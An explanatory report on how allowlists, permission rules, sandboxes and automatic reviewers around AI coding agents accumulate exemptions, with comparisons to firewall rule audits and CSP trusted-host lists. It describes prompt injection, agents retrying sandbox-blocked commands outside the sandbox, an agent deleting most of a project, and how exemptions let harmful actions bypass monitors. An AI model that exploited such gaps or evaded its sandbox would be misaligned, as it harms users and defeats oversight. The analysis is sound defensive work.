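# Allowlists and exemptions in the guardrails around AI agents

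## What is an exemption, and where does it sit among an agent's guardrails?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug will read the code, change it, run the project's tests and try again if they fail. It often does this on a computer where it can reach the user's own files and passwords. Vendors therefore add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can block, flag or record an action. An exemption is a standing decision to let a particular command, path, tool or site skip a check. Users make exemptions, usually to save time, and so do the companies that build agents or deploy them to their staff.

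Agents need checking partly because they make mistakes and partly because of prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the text steers the agent away from its user's instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent for a library's opening hours, and someone has added a line to the library's web page asking any AI model to end its answer with a limerick. If the user gets the opening hours and a limerick, the injection worked. A malicious line might ask for a private file instead. Injection can work because the model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. Michael and Roesner (2026) write in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

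Vendors catch some injection attempts. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email worded like a typical injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. But OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide to its coding agent Codex, warns that an agent with network access may follow untrusted instructions it finds there. This remaining risk is the reason to put guardrails outside the model.

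### The layers, and one test run through them

The AI company Anthropic documents its coding agent, Claude Code, in enough detail to follow a single action from start to finish. The first layer is a set of rules in settings files. A deny rule blocks matching actions, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user first, and an allow rule lets matching actions run without asking. If no rule matches, the user may get a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. A classifier, here a second model, can approve or block the action in the user's place. The next layer is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a running command can reach. Logging records the decision and the result. Organisations can also add hooks, which are their own scripts that run before the rules. A hook can refuse an action, but Claude Code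 still checks the deny and ask rules when a hook approves one.

Suppose the agent has just changed some JavaScript code and is about to run the project's tests with `npm test`. In Manual mode, where the user reviews actions, no rule matches yet, so a prompt appears. It shows the command and offers four answers: yes, yes without asking again, yes with a switch to automatic review, and no. If the user picks the second, Claude Code saves an allow rule that holds in future sessions anywhere in that code repository. That one keypress creates an exemption a little wider than the command shown, because the saved rule, `npm test *`, also covers the command with anything added after it. But the prompt displays that pattern, and Claude Code offers to save a rule only when it can show the user everything the rule would permit.

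On the next test run, Claude Code checks the command against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrow allow rule. Only the allow rule matches here, so this time the tests start without prompting the user.

Recent versions of Claude Code use auto mode, which turns on the classifier, by default for interactive sessions. In this mode, a matching rule still settles most actions immediately, and only the rest go to the classifier. For example, a narrow rule for `npm test` stays in force, so the classifier never receives that command. Claude Code does suspend some very broad rules in auto mode, including interpreter rules. These allow a program that runs code, such as Python, so in practice they permit almost anything.

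Some exemptions come from the vendor. In every mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search a file, without prompting the user. Users cannot edit the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule to restore a check. In auto mode, most edits to files in the project folder also skip the classifier.

The sandbox, by contrast, acts after approval. The operating system enforces it on the running process, so it holds even if the tests do more than their name suggests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains the file limits as a way to keep a prompt-injected agent from altering sensitive system files. But Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it covers shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) but not the agent's built-in file and web tools. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside,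 and Anthropic notes that a matching allow rule also approves the retry, with no prompt. A user who only wanted to stop being asked about tests may therefore have lifted the file and network limits too. A stricter setting turns such retries off.

Codex starts from the sandbox instead. By default, its commands can write only to the current workspace and cannot use the network, and Codex asks the user for approval mainly when an action would exceed those limits. Its automatic reviewer, if turned on, examines only actions that already need approval. An allow rule in Codex is therefore an explicit exemption from the sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's internal set-up, which lets common harmless commands, such as those for viewing proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval.

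Products apply the layers in different orders, so the same settings can have different effects. Suppose a user allows all commands for the version-control program git but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which sends code to a server. Claude Code will prompt before each push. Docker's *Permissions*, the guide for its agent software, gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so the allow rule takes effect and the push goes ahead without a prompt.

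Who can make an exemption also depends on the layer. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for its Claude Code users, nobody can override an administrator's deny rule, but users can let sandboxed commands read more files.

### Permitted, unreviewed, unrecorded

The test example distinguishes three things that people often confuse. Permission to act means the action may happen. Exemption from review means it happens without any person or classifier examining it first. Exemption from recording means it leaves no record for an investigator to find. A user who answers "yes" once gives only permission, while one who answers "yes, and don't ask again" gives permission now and also exempts every later run from review.

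Neither answer switches off the logs. If an organisation collects Claude Code's event records, running a test under a saved rule still produces one, but Anthropic labels the decision only as "config". That label covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, the current mode and several other causes, and the event doesn't show which applied. An investigator can therefore learn that the command ran without a prompt, but not which exemption to remove.

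Many installations will not have even that much. Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, notes that event export from Claude Code is opt-in and hides prompts and command details by default. OpenAI also ships Codex with export turned off. Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's machine, which helps if someone looks there, but an organisation that keeps the defaults gets no central record of what ran under its exemptions. OpenAI collects these records internally, and its security team uses them to work out whether a suspicious event was an attack, a harmless mistake or normal work.

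### Lists of permitted things and lists of forbidden things

An allowlist names what may pass and leaves everything else blocked or questioned, while a list of forbidden things, often called a denylist, lets through everything it doesn't name. If someone leaves a harmless command off an allowlist, the user gets an unnecessary prompt and soon notices, but a dangerous command left off a denylist runs, and there may be nothing to notice until later. Commands are also hard to block with a denylist because one program can usually be started in more than one way. Anthropic says its own deny rules match the form of a command the agent usually produces and are not a security boundary around the program.

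An allowlist is safe only while its entries stay narrow. OpenAI's Codex has an optional network filter that uses an allowlist. While the list is empty, commands can't reach any outside address. Each entry allows one site, or a site and its subdomains. But the filter also accepts a single asterisk, which makes it work as a denylist by allowing every public address the user has not explicitly denied.

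How exposed a user is depends on how the agent handles unlisted actions as well as on the rules themselves. With the same allow rules, Claude Code prompts the user about most unlisted actions in Manual mode and sends most of them to the classifier in auto mode. A setting for unattended work refuses them. Anthropic notes that allow rules have no effect in the mode that bypasses permissions, because nearly everything runs anyway. The remaining protection in that mode comes mainly from the deny rules.

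### What users are actually offered

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems in which users as well as vendors can influence an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex.

The 21 research proposals set policies in different ways. Five predict a policy from the request or its context and give the user no way to state one. Six accept ordinary language. Five offer fixed choices like a phone's "always", "once" or "never", and one of these also accepts ordinary language. Three label data as public or private, two provide structured rules, and one lets users write their own code. Only six of the 21 clearly let people change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions.

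The commercial agents were more uniform. Four offered fixed choices and prompted users often. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser and had no permission settings. In ChatGPT's chat mode, the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance, so users could not create an exemption. Codex had an automatic reviewer, but users could only switch it on for all tools in a session at once.

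Two of the findings directly concern exemptions. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. In Claude Cowork, once a user had let a session read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without the access, but an old session kept it when reopened.

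These tests were run from outside closed products that change quickly, so they show what happened but not why. The email result is still fairly solid. Michael and Roesner reproduced it at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A user of these products could have an exemption they never made, or be unable to remove one they did make.

### How much an exemption costs

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters even when the monitor, meaning whoever or whatever reviews the remaining actions, is good. Let *e* be the share of harmful actions that fall under exemptions, and let *m* be the share of the other harmful actions that the monitor misses. Then:

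total missed = *e* + (1 − *e*)*m*

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of harmful actions are exempt from monitoring (*e* = 20%) and the monitor misses 10% of those it examines (*m* = 10%). Out of 100 harmful actions, 20 skip the monitor and it misses 8 of the other 80, so 28 get through. Halving the monitor's miss rate to 5% lowers the total only to 24, and even a perfect monitor would leave the 20 exempt actions. Halving the exempted share instead lowers the total to 19, because 10 actions skip the monitor and it misses 9 of the other 90.

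The formula is easy to misapply because *e* is the share of harmful actions that are exempt, not the share of all actions. An exemption for test runs might remove much of an agent's daily activity from review but few of its harmful actions, while a careless entry that the agent rarely uses could exempt a large share of the harmful ones. *e* can also rise, since an attacker who can guess what is on the list has a reason to aim for it. The formula can overstate the risk too, because it counts every exempted harmful action as missed, even where a sandbox still limits the damage.

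### Three ways an exemption fails

An exemption may cover more than its author meant. In Claude Code, the rule `ls *`, with a space, permits the `ls` command, which lists a folder's contents. Without the space, `ls*` also permits `lsof`, a different program that lists open files.

The checker may misinterpret the text it is matching. Claude Code checks a command's text before the shell (the program that executes the command) interprets it. Anthropic acknowledges in its notes on dangerous deletions that the shell may interpret a command differently from Claude Code. The software withholds automatic approval when it cannot rule out a dangerous deletion.

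What an approved command runs may also change after approval. A rule that allows `npm test`, for example, allows whatever tests the project contains that day. Anthropic warns of a more serious risk when a user exempts a script in the project folder from the sandbox, because the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access.

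## How do exemptions build up around AI agents?

Exemptions usually start with repeated permission prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that someone who reviews every action may have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. That user can keep answering, tell the agent not to ask again about a command, save a broader rule, or turn the prompts off. Each successive option saves more time and exempts more of the agent's work from review.

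### From one prompt to no prompts

Codex, like Claude Code, offers standing exemptions in its prompts. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user wanted to replace one word in one file. The agent wrote a short script to do it, and the prompt offered "Yes, and don't ask again" for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Choosing that option would also have exempted later edits with the same command.

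Other products offer wider choices. In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, the user can approve the exact command, any command that starts the same way, or all terminal commands. According to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, the approval can last for the session, for the project or for all future sessions. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, most saved approvals apply to one project. But GitHub explains that if a user permanently approves a single web address, Copilot CLI allows the whole domain in every session.

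One click can also produce a very broad rule. *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a developer's blog post with a screenshot from January 2026, shows Claude Code asking to run a command in PowerShell, a program that runs code. The developer chose "don't ask again", and Claude Code saved an interpreter rule covering every PowerShell command in that project.

Users also have a reason to broaden rules by hand. A Claude Code rule without a wildcard matches only one exact command, and agents often write different commands for the same job, so users keep getting permission prompts for jobs they thought they had already approved.

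People who choose "Always Allow" may not want the agent to have permission every time. In a small study of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said before the test that they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Participants then tried a system whose standing permissions covered a limited scope instead of a whole tool. They chose these permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "Always Allow" in the ordinary system. The narrower option therefore led people to create more exemptions, but each one permitted less.

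Some users eventually switch the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites a February 2026 Anthropic study which found that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the figure at over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experience may make people more trusting, but people who were comfortable with automatic approval from the start may also be more likely to keep using the product.

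Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. Since people mostly publish such reports after something has gone wrong, the count can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm. But the reports show how prompts can push users to give up other protections. For example, when a sandbox blocks a test suite or a build, some agents offer to run the command again outside it, and repeated offers lead users to disable the sandbox entirely. One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

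### How common these exemptions are

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's automatic reviewer would become the default on most of its paid plans. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives usage figures that are percentages of different totals, so the table lists what each is a percentage of.

| What Anthropic counted | Figure | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
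| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% | Permission prompts |
| Plans that users reject | 39% | Plans that Claude presents for approval |
| Users who had manually created an allow rule for shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Users with a rule allowing any shell command | 5% | Not stated: active command-line users, or only those with rules |
| Other users with an interpreter rule | 43% | Not stated: active command-line users, or only those with rules |
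| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The source doesn't say which group some of its percentages refer to, and this matters most for the 5% and the 43%. If both are shares of all active command-line users, then 48% of those users had a very broad rule, which is nearly all of the 49.5% who had created any rule. If they are shares of the people with rules, then about 24% of active command-line users had a very broad one. Depending on the reading, about a quarter or about half of these users had exempted almost anything an agent might do in the shell.

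The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That growth may not have lasted, because Anthropic began making auto mode the default on August 14, and users who see fewer prompts have less reason to write rules. Existing rules stay in the settings file, though. Auto mode suspends the broad ones, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

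The 62% figure includes anyone who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" even once, so it doesn't measure habitual use. The 25% figure comes closer, although it gives more weight to people who start many sessions. None of the figures directly measures exemption drift, which is the growing gap between the exemptions in force and those that still have a good reason. To measure it, Anthropic would also need to know which rules people still use and why they made them.

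Anthropic had a product to promote when it published these numbers. Its announcement presents automatic review as safer than asking the user, and a high approval rate supports that case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a slightly lower rate, 93%, in March 2026. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful.

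### Why a rule for Python permits almost anything

How much a rule permits depends on the program it names. A rule for `ls` permits little more than listing files. A rule for Python permits much more, because Python runs whatever code it receives, and that code can read a private document, delete a folder or send data to a website. Under the rule `python:*`, Claude Code checks only that the command starts with `python`, not what the script does.

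Suppose a user creates this rule to stop prompts about a script that redraws some charts. A week later, the agent writes and runs a different script that deletes old files. Both commands start with `python`, so in Manual mode the second script also runs without a prompt. The rule exempts every Python program the agent might write, though the user only meant to exempt the chart script.

Deny rules don't solve this. A user can block `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but a Python script can still delete them. Anthropic warns that rules protecting particular files don't stop a script that opens those files itself. Some development tools create the same problem because they run other commands. A rule for `devbox run *`, for example, covers any command that follows `devbox run`.

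An interpreter rule is still slightly narrower than bypass mode. The agent's other tools, such as the web fetcher, keep their own checks, and a sandbox limits the script if the user has turned one on. Anthropic nevertheless describes interpreter rules as in practice essentially the same as allowing every shell command.

Keeping the prompt would not always help either. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. They found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of their 290 reports. Users may learn little from reading prompts that don't show what a script will do, which makes "don't ask again" more tempting.

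### How practitioners decide

Anthropic's figures show what users clicked but not why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners about their reasons. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 people who used agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and sorted the answers into themes. They built a survey from those themes, and 115 practitioners completed it. They put the permission questions only to the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission.

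About 48% of the 107 respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default (they could choose more than one answer). When a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, 77% look more closely, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected.

Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to approve access if it was read-only. More than 80% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when the access had clear limits, and 57% when they trusted the tool or its vendor. 67% were less likely to approve something that didn't fit the task. 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% ruled out full administrator access.

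The interviews help explain why people stop applying these standards. One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeats the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Two others said they hardly review anything when rushing to deliver. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many of them. About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on.

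Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A user who clicks "yes" twenty times may trust the action, be tired, or have a deadline. The difference matters for systems that learn permissions from past choices. Michael and Roesner found two research proposals that update their rules from a user's decisions but give the user no way to prevent or undo the updates. In such a system, a user who approves actions out of fatigue can create an exemption without choosing "don't ask again".

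In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested whether it helps to have people set their rules in advance, before they are tired. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the rules blocked less overreach than asking about every action or using an automatic reviewer did. Participants who wrote standing rules set most of them to "ask", which sent the decisions back to prompts, and most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person approved them at a prompt.

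Yan's participants had no professional software background, so practising developers might choose differently. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers partly through professional contacts and social media, and relied on them to describe their own behaviour. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share who skim or approve by default may be higher.

### The case for exempting routine actions

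A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only 1 in 100 of the actions an agent proposes deserves a refusal, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a user may reject a harmless plan to get a different design, while few people have a preference about how an agent searches a folder.

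On this view, exemptions are a reasonable answer to needless prompts. Checking the same test command for the fortieth time takes attention and rarely prevents a problem. Exempting it may also improve review, because people are more likely to read three prompts a day than three hundred. Interruptions also slow work. Anthropic reports that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The comparison wasn't controlled, so those people may already have been more productive.

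Even bypass mode can be sensible in the right place. Anthropic advises users to turn it on only in isolated environments, such as a container (a closed-off space on the computer for running programs), where the agent can't cause damage. Anthropic's figure of 25% doesn't separate isolated sessions from ones on a laptop full of personal files. Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed had thought about what to exempt, and combined blanket approval with firm limits on credentials or sensitive code.

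These arguments are strongest for narrow rules. They are much weaker for an interpreter rule, because it covers code that isn't routine, even though the prompts that annoyed the user may all have been. The rule also removes the occasional unusual prompt that a tired user might still have noticed. If Anthropic's percentages refer to all active command-line users, most people with shell rules had exempted much more than routine actions.

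### Exemptions that users inherit

Vendors supply many rules by default. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules for shell commands in six coding agents and found about 150 in Claude Code, 122 in VS Code's Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor. These totals include rules that block an action or prompt the user, so they overstate the number of exemptions. OpenCode, Cursor and Codex also let the agent write anywhere in the project folder by default, and OpenAI gives Codex users preset lists of permitted domains.

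Some defaults are much broader. VS Code can run an agent in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project. These sessions always use the "Allow all" level, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. A separate copy makes unwanted code changes easier to discard, but a user who picks it for that reason also gives up approval prompts.

Exemptions can spread from person to person through shared projects. A developer can save Claude Code's allow rules in a project's repository, and everyone who downloads the project receives them. Claude Code lists the rules and applies them only after the user agrees to trust the folder. The user can object, but a single answer accepts the whole list. Untrusted text in a project can also influence how broad a permission an agent requests, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Approval to Abuse*.

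People also copy settings from guides and papers. Two social science papers from June 2026, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, print the same settings file for readers to paste into a project. The file allows every shell command, file edit and file read, but it also turns on the sandbox, blocks the agent's web tools and denies access to several places where people keep passwords and keys. Someone who copies only the allow rules gets a broad exemption without those limits.

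It's hard to say how common this copying is. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found only 31 that declared permissions. Many personal rules never reach a public repository, because Claude Code saves "don't ask again" rules in a local file that developers normally keep out of version control. The survey also found that 74% of the configuration files had two or fewer recorded changes, compared with 24% of the files that automate a project's builds and tests. This might mean people write agent settings once and forget them, but some of the files may be new.

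Administrators also add exceptions when an automatic reviewer blocks legitimate work. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in. If a company's agents upload reports to its own cloud storage, the classifier may treat the upload as a leak until someone lists that storage as trusted. Anthropic advises organisations to review denials to find out what to add. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, but Anthropic doesn't say how many denials were false alarms.

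An exception added this way can outlast the problem that prompted it. The administrator wants to fix one blocked upload, but the new entry may cover every later upload to the same place. Claude Code combines the entries in the organisation's settings with those in each developer's settings. Anthropic explains that developers can add exceptions but can't remove the ones their organisation supplies. If the company stops using that storage, the entry stays on the list until an administrator deletes it.

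## What do firewalls and websites' lists of trusted hosts show about long-lived exceptions?

Network administrators have dealt with leftover entries like these for decades. A firewall sits between two networks, such as a company's network and the internet, and controls which traffic may cross. *Outsourcing SAT-based Verification Computations in Network Security* (2025) explains that a firewall compares each packet (a small unit of network data) with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it follows a default, which in a well-run firewall is to block. Each rule that lets traffic through is therefore a standing exemption from that default.

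The order of the rules matters. Suppose the first rule lets every office computer reach every internal server, and the second blocks office computers from the payroll server. The first rule already allows the traffic to payroll, so the second never takes effect, and an administrator who reads only the second will think payroll is protected. Network researchers call this shadowing, and *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) lists it as one of four ways firewall rules can interfere with each other. Claude Code avoids this particular mistake because it checks all deny rules first.

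### What Wool found in company firewalls

Companies treat their firewall rules as highly sensitive, so outsiders rarely get to study them. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, could do so because he had co-founded a company that sells software for auditing them. His paper *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) examined 37 rule sets from Check Point firewalls, collected in 2000 and 2001, for 12 types of error. Two examples are letting any kind of traffic in from outside and letting people manage the firewall over an unencrypted connection, and almost 80% of the firewalls had both. Nine of the 12 types appeared in more than half of the rule sets, and only one firewall had as few as one error.

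Wool's follow-up, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, covers 84 rule sets collected between 2003 and 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco PIX firewalls. This time he looked for 36 types of error that could occur in either product. He found that 42% of the firewalls let in Microsoft's file- and printer-sharing services from outside, a route that many internet worms had used. Over 60% had a rule that allowed any kind of traffic from some source to any destination. The most common error, found in over 80%, was letting more than 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, though Wool notes that this may be acceptable in a small company.

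Both studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. For Check Point firewalls, the second study measures complexity as:

complexity = rules × interfaces + objects

An interface is the firewall's connection to one network, and an object is a named address or group of addresses that rules can refer to. Wool multiplies the number of rules by the number of interfaces because each Check Point rule applies at every interface. The medians in his sample were 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects, and a firewall with those numbers would have a complexity of 79 × 4 + 572 = 888. The median complexity was 1,117, which can differ from 888 because the medians can come from different firewalls. For Cisco firewalls, he counted the lines in the configuration file and subtracted 50 for standard text.

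Wool then fitted a line to the results from both vendors:

number of errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

The formula predicts about 14 errors for a firewall with a complexity of 888, which matches the median number of errors for Check Point firewalls. It adds eight errors for each tenfold increase in complexity. The formula is only rough. Cisco firewalls had a median complexity of 315, for which it predicts about 10 errors, but their median was 6.

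It also doesn't show what a clean-up would achieve. Taken literally, it implies that deleting 40 of the 79 rules would lower the complexity from 888 to 728 and remove less than one error. But Wool counted each type of error once, however many rules caused it, so deleting 40 narrow rules might remove no errors, while deleting the only rule that lets everything in would remove one. In the first study, even two of the simplest rule sets had six or more errors.

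Newer firewall software did not reliably reduce errors. In the first study, the average fell from 9.63 errors on older versions of Check Point's software to 7.17 on newer ones, although the newer versions had safer defaults that could have prevented five of the 12 errors. Wool thinks the drop was not larger because companies that upgraded existing firewalls kept their old settings, so only new rule sets got the full benefit. In the second study, the version made no significant difference for either vendor. All 36 of those errors came from rules that administrators had written themselves, which new defaults don't change. Similarly, a safer version of an AI agent may not protect long-standing users unless it also treats their saved rules differently, as Claude Code's auto mode does when it suspends the broadest ones.

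Wool's samples were small compared with the hundreds of thousands of firewalls that companies were running, and he didn't choose them at random. They came from organisations willing to pay for an audit or auditing software, some apparently because they could no longer manage their rules, so the error rates may be higher than for firewalls in general. Wool also had a commercial interest in the subject. But he may have missed some errors, because he didn't know what each company meant to allow and judged the rules only against general good practice. The link between complexity and errors is more convincing than the error rates, because it appeared in both samples and for both vendors.

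Neither study recorded how old each rule was or whether anyone still needed it. The nearest evidence on age comes from the first study, in which firewalls running on Sun's computers, which were more typical of large organisations, tended to have more errors. Wool suggests that these systems had longer histories and that more administrators had managed them.

### Once in, never out

Some people who manage firewalls describe the usual practice as "once in, never out". An administrator who deletes a rule that some forgotten system needs will break that system and get complaints, while keeping an unneeded rule has no visible effect. People who notice that they have more access than they should may also find it too useful to mention.

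In a case published in 2008, an organisation wanted to know which of about 350 rules on one firewall it still used. Analysts compared the rules with six months of logs and found that a sizeable number had matched no traffic. With the organisation's agreement, they drew up a new version that left out every rule with fewer than 1,000 matches in that time, except for two ranges of addresses. They then used software to check what the new version would change. It was much shorter, but some of its rules still interfered with each other.

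A threshold like this measures how often a rule is used, which is only a rough guide to whether anyone needs it. A thousand matches in six months is between five and six a day, so some of the rules below the threshold were in regular use. A rule for a yearly task or an emergency backup might match nothing in six months and still matter. That made the comparison of the two versions useful, because people could see what the firewall would start blocking before it did so.

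Another organisation cleaned up its rules by hand while moving them to a new firewall, then ran the old and new firewalls side by side for nearly two years. The new firewall started with fewer rules that were partly overridden by others. But staff were expected to make most changes on both firewalls, and both steadily gained rules, including partly overridden ones. The clean-up hadn't changed how people added rules, and its benefit was gone within two years. This is a single case, so it doesn't establish how long the benefit of a clean-up usually lasts.

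Copying old rules also caused mistakes. Support staff at one site re-entered 353 rules by hand on a replacement firewall. The new firewall had 12 blocking rules where the old one had six, and other rules were missing or out of order. The total didn't reveal these mistakes because it was 354, as expected with the one extra rule the new firewall needed.

More recent figures on unused rules come mainly from companies that sell tools for managing them. In July 2025, one of them, FireMon, reported that 30% of its new customers' firewall rules were unused and 62.6% had no recorded owner or documentation. In its next figures, 69% were unused and 45% had no recorded owner or documentation. Lagonsin (2026), in *FireMon launches Insights 2.0 amid firewall risk concerns*, says the later analysis covered 9.2 million policy checks. The share of unused rules is unlikely to have more than doubled across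 all companies in a year, so FireMon's customers or methods probably changed. Its figures suggest that unused rules are common but don't give a reliable rate.

Public auditors have no product to sell, but they publish less detail. In *Firewall Administration* (2025), the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration reported deficiencies in how the agency reviewed and configured the rules on its hundreds of firewalls, but withheld the specifics for security reasons. Government Technology reported that an earlier audit had found Michigan failing to review its firewall rules regularly. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Firewalls* (2026) reports about 46,000 rules on about 250 state firewalls in June 2026, an average of 184 each. A new audit is due late in 2026.

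Regular review is possible, though it can take years to set up. The Provincial Auditor of Saskatchewan's *Securing the Data Centre* follows up on a 2019 recommendation that a ministry tighten its data centre's firewalls. By the end of 2024, the ministry had a formal process for reviewing firewall rules and acting on risky ones, and used software to track them continually.

### When a trusted host is the weak point

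Websites keep lists of exceptions too. Many web pages run small programs, called scripts, in the visitor's browser. In a cross-site scripting attack, someone gets their own script into another site's page, for example through a comment box that doesn't filter what people type. Content Security Policy (CSP) is meant to limit the damage. The site sends the browser a list of hosts it trusts, and the browser refuses to load scripts from anywhere else. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the standard that defines CSP, gives the example of a company that accepts scripts only from its own content server. Many sites also use other companies' scripts, for visitor statistics or maps, so their lists are longer.

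In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google tested how well these lists worked. They searched an index of about 106 billion web pages and found CSP on about 1.7 million hosts, with 26,011 different policies among them. For each policy, they checked automatically whether an attacker who had found a cross-site scripting flaw could still run a script.

| Policies | Number | Trusted at least one unsafe host | Failed to stop scripts, for any reason |
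|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 26,011 | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Active policies meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Active policies without an obviously unsafe setting | 2,437 | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The lists caused only part of the 94.72%. Some policies weren't active or weren't meant to restrict scripts. Of the rest, 87.63% used the `unsafe-inline` setting without the safeguard that makes it harmless. This setting lets the browser run scripts written directly into the page, which removes the protection no matter which hosts are listed. Developers often need it because their sites would otherwise require extensive rewriting. The last row of the table is better evidence about the lists. The developers of those policies had avoided the obvious shortcuts, but 41.65% of the policies still listed a host that made them ineffective.

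Most of the unsafe hosts were popular, legitimate services. Of the 15 hosts that sites trusted most often, 12 let an attacker bypass the policy, and two more did so if the site had another common setting turned on. The researchers' automated checks found no bypass through the remaining host.

Attackers could use these hosts without breaking into them. Some hosts offered data services that let the requester choose part of a reply, which the browser would then run as a script. Others stored AngularJS, a popular programming library that can carry out instructions it finds in a page. Neither feature was dangerous on its own, so the hosts' owners had little reason to remove it. But a site that trusted a host for one harmless script also trusted everything else on it. Developers could limit an entry to one folder, though browsers didn't reliably enforce that limit when a request was redirected.

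Long lists were especially weak because one unsafe host is enough to make a policy fail. If each trusted host had a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a list of 12 would have a 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, chance of failing. Real hosts aren't independent, since many sites choose the same popular ones, but Weichselbaum and colleagues found a similar pattern. Very short lists were still quite safe, but at the median length of 12 hosts, the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies.

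Careful maintenance didn't solve the problem even for Google. In February 2015, it introduced a list of trusted hosts for Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Developers had to make five major changes to the list that year as the application and the services it used changed. The list grew to 15 long entries and still had to include at least one unsafe service.

The researchers proposed approving individual scripts instead of hosts. Each time a site sends a page, it includes a nonce, a random value used only once, and attaches the same value to every script it wants to run. An attacker who inserts a script can't guess the value, so the browser won't run the script. They also proposed a setting called `strict-dynamic`, which lets an approved script load others without listing their hosts. When Google Maps Activities switched to this system, its developers could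 simplify the policy, and they had not changed it again by the time the paper appeared.

This is one application, described by the people who designed the replacement. They acknowledged that the replacement has weaknesses. For example, if an attacker can change the address from which an approved script loads another, `strict-dynamic` lets the attacker's script run, whereas a list of hosts might have blocked it. They still expected nonces to stop a large majority of attacks, and based this on hundreds of cross-site scripting flaws in Google's records.

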